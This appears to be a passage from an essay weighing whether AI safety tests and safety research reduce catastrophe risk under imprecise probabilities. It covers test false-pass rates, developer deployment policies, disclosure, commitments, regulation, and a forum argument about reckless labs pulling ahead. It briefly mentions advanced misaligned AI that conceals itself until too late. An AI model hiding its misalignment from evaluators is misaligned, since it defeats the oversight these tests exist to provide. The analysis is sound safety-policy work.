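Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* criticizes maximality. Suppose a funder can choose from three projects, which a two-member committee has scored. The first member scores them 10, 0 and 4, and the second scores them 0, 10 and 4. Maximality permits the third project because neither of the others scores higher with both members. But tossing a coin between the first two has an expected score of 5 for each member, which is higher than the third project's 4. A person with imprecise beliefs can therefore still rule out some options. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) makes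 the related point that once people can randomise, maximality permits only options that are best under at least one probability function.

Thornley's essay won first prize among 76 entries in a forum competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the judges saw some promise in the winning approaches but had not significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni and Clifton were two of the three judges, so the judges' reaction is weak evidence that the critics were wrong.

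### When is the sign of a test settled?

Jim Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland*, another entry, suggests starting from a case in which one action is clearly better, then adding complications one at a time to find where the comparison becomes arbitrary. The same approach works for a safety test. Suppose, as before, that one system in ten is dangerous, but the test's false pass rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6.

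| Developer | Change in risk if the test misses 20% | Change in risk if it misses 60% | Under maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploys regardless | 0 | 0 | No effect |
| Deploys by default, stops for half of fails | −0.04 | −0.02 | Test reduces risk |
| Mixed | −0.008 | +0.016 | Undetermined |
| Holds unless the test passes | +0.02 | +0.06 | Test increases risk |

If a company would certainly have deployed a system anyway, doubt about whether it heeds warnings is therefore no reason to avoid testing. Doubt about whether the company would have held the system back without the test matters more.

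For the mixed developer, the sign depends on the false pass rate. Magnus Vinding objects to maximality because one function that gives a different result can override all the others. He suggests comparing the midpoints of the ranges instead, which would still give a verdict here. The midpoint is +0.004, a weak reason not to test. Clifton doubts that such a rule can guide decisions, because the ends of the ranges are so vague. That worry is fair in this case. If the highest plausible false pass rate were 0.45 instead of 0.6, the midpoint would be −0.0005, and the rule would favor testing.

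The research behind the test is more likely to reduce risk overall if it also gives engineers a way to make deployed systems less dangerous. At a false pass rate of 0.6, the mixed developer's risk is 6.6% with the test and 5% without it. A fix that makes deployed systems more than about 24% less dangerous brings the risk with the test below 5%, so the research then reduces risk across the whole range. If the company has only a 90% chance of adopting the fix and offsets 30% of the gain by taking more risk, the fix has to remove about 38% of the danger when used.

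No such fix can settle the question for a developer that would have withheld the system without the test, because that developer's risk without the test is zero. A funder who can't rule out that kind of developer still has no clear answer, at least if the funder counts only catastrophes.

The 24% figure answers only the objection that false passes might outweigh the good the research does. It doesn't cover other ways a project could backfire, such as speeding up AI development or drawing people away from better work, and it can't cover effects nobody has thought of, so it doesn't answer DiGiovanni's wider argument. Toby Crisford's *A case for ignoring unawareness* defends setting unknown effects aside by favoring simple, robust arguments. People who accept that defense can act on the calculation, while those who reject it would have the same difficulty with any other use of their money.

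### What can a researcher or funder do?

The table below shows how the probability of catastrophe at the mixed developer changes when the test is accompanied by something else, compared with having no test.

| What accompanies the test | Change in risk, for false pass rates from 0.2 to 0.6 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.008 to +0.016 |
| A fix that makes deployed systems 30% less dangerous | −0.021 to −0.004 |
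| A stated false pass rate, which leads the company to release 60% of systems that pass instead of 90% | −0.014 to −0.002 |
| A promise, which the company keeps, to hold back every system that fails | −0.032 to +0.004 |
| A law under which the company releases every system that passes and none that fail | −0.030 to +0.010 |

Research that produces fixes is a good option under this uncertainty, but *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that research which gets AI to do what people want also makes it more capable, and so more likely to be deployed. If safety is very hard, a system that seems safe when it is deployed probably isn't. The post considers this less of a problem if safety failures are gradual, because every bit of research then helps.

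Reporting a test's false pass rate alongside its result takes much less work than building a fix. Evaluators rarely know the exact rate, but they could report that a model passed a test that may miss up to six in ten dangerous systems. In the table, this disclosure settles the sign because it makes the company warier of a pass. The company also releases fewer safe systems, so its leaders may prefer evaluators who leave the figure out. Evaluators could also settle the sign by showing that the true rate is below one third, the mixed developer's break-even rate.

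A company's promise to tie its decisions to a test's results almost settles whether the test raises or lowers risk. If the company is going to run the test anyway, the promise lowers risk by 0.012 to 0.024 compared with the same test and no promise. That comparison is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to campaign for such promises, while someone deciding whether to build a new test needs the figures in the table.

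The same is true of policy work. At companies that already test, the law lowers risk by 0.006 to 0.022, so it helps across the whole range. But, like the drug-style regulation discussed earlier, it makes false passes matter more. If 100 of 1,000 systems are dangerous and a test misses 40 of those, the mixed developer releases 18 of the 60 dangerous systems that fail the test and 36 of the 40 that pass. Under the law, it releases none of the 60 and all of the 40. Dangerous releases fall from 54 to 40, but all of the remaining ones are systems the test wrongly passed.

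Better tests therefore prevent more dangerous releases when deployment decisions respond to them. Cutting the false pass rate from 0.4 to 0.3 prevents 6 dangerous releases per 1,000 systems at the mixed developer and 10 under the law. A funder who supports laws that give tests more authority has a stronger reason to fund accurate tests too.

### Does safety research give reckless developers the lead?

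A forum post from 2026, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, makes the strongest case for putting policy first. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.) The post rests on four premises:

1. Labs with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Cautious labs improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones.
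3. Reckless labs are more likely to kill everyone.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious labs adopt more of the safety standards that researchers develop than reckless labs do.

New research then slows the cautious labs, and the reckless ones pull ahead. Investment and AI-assisted research widen the gap until cautious labs are almost irrelevant. On this view, strong research is worse than weak research when policy is weak, and the best outcome is strong research backed by government enforcement. The post recommends spending more on lobbying and advocacy, if possible without cutting research budgets.

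This argument applies even if the research is entirely correct and gives no false assurance. The harm would come from developers who respond to it properly while their rivals don't.

An example shows how much the argument depends on speed. Suppose two labs are equally likely to be the first to build very powerful AI, and whichever is first determines what happens. The cautious lab's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the reckless lab's has a 20% chance, so the overall risk is 12.5%. New research cuts the cautious lab's figure to 2%, while the reckless lab ignores it. Overall risk rises only if the cautious lab's chance of being first drops from 50% to below about 42%. If the reckless lab adopts just enough of the research to cut its own figure to 18%, the cautious lab's chance of being first would have to drop below about 34%.

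Events in 2026 give some support to the second premise, which the post calls perhaps its weakest. Amodei said that Anthropic had probably lost much of its lead by holding Mythos back. The post also mentions that the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which kept federal contractors from using its products. But Anthropic was still among the leaders months later, and xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report and did not take the lead.

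According to the post, unsafe labs might also suffer failures that set them back, but an advanced misaligned AI may not reveal itself until it is too late. OpenAI's training pauses after security incidents are mild examples of such setbacks. In Gan's race model, rivals also slow down somewhat when one lab does, though this may not hold for a rival that doesn't believe in the danger.

The fourth premise is most plausible for safeguards that take a lot of time or money. Even a reckless lab may adopt a safeguard that takes little of either, and a cautious lab that adopts it loses little speed. The post acknowledges that some research makes safety testing cheaper, and such research could help cautious labs keep up. The argument is therefore more a reason to consider the time and money labs would need to adopt the results when choosing research than a reason to stop doing it.

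Uncertainty about whether deployment responds to safety assurance is also a good reason to fund policy work, since a law could make reckless labs adopt expensive safeguards too. But legislators can only require safeguards that somebody has developed. If funders moved all their money to advocacy and it succeeded in three years, regulators could enforce standards but would have three years' less research to base them on.
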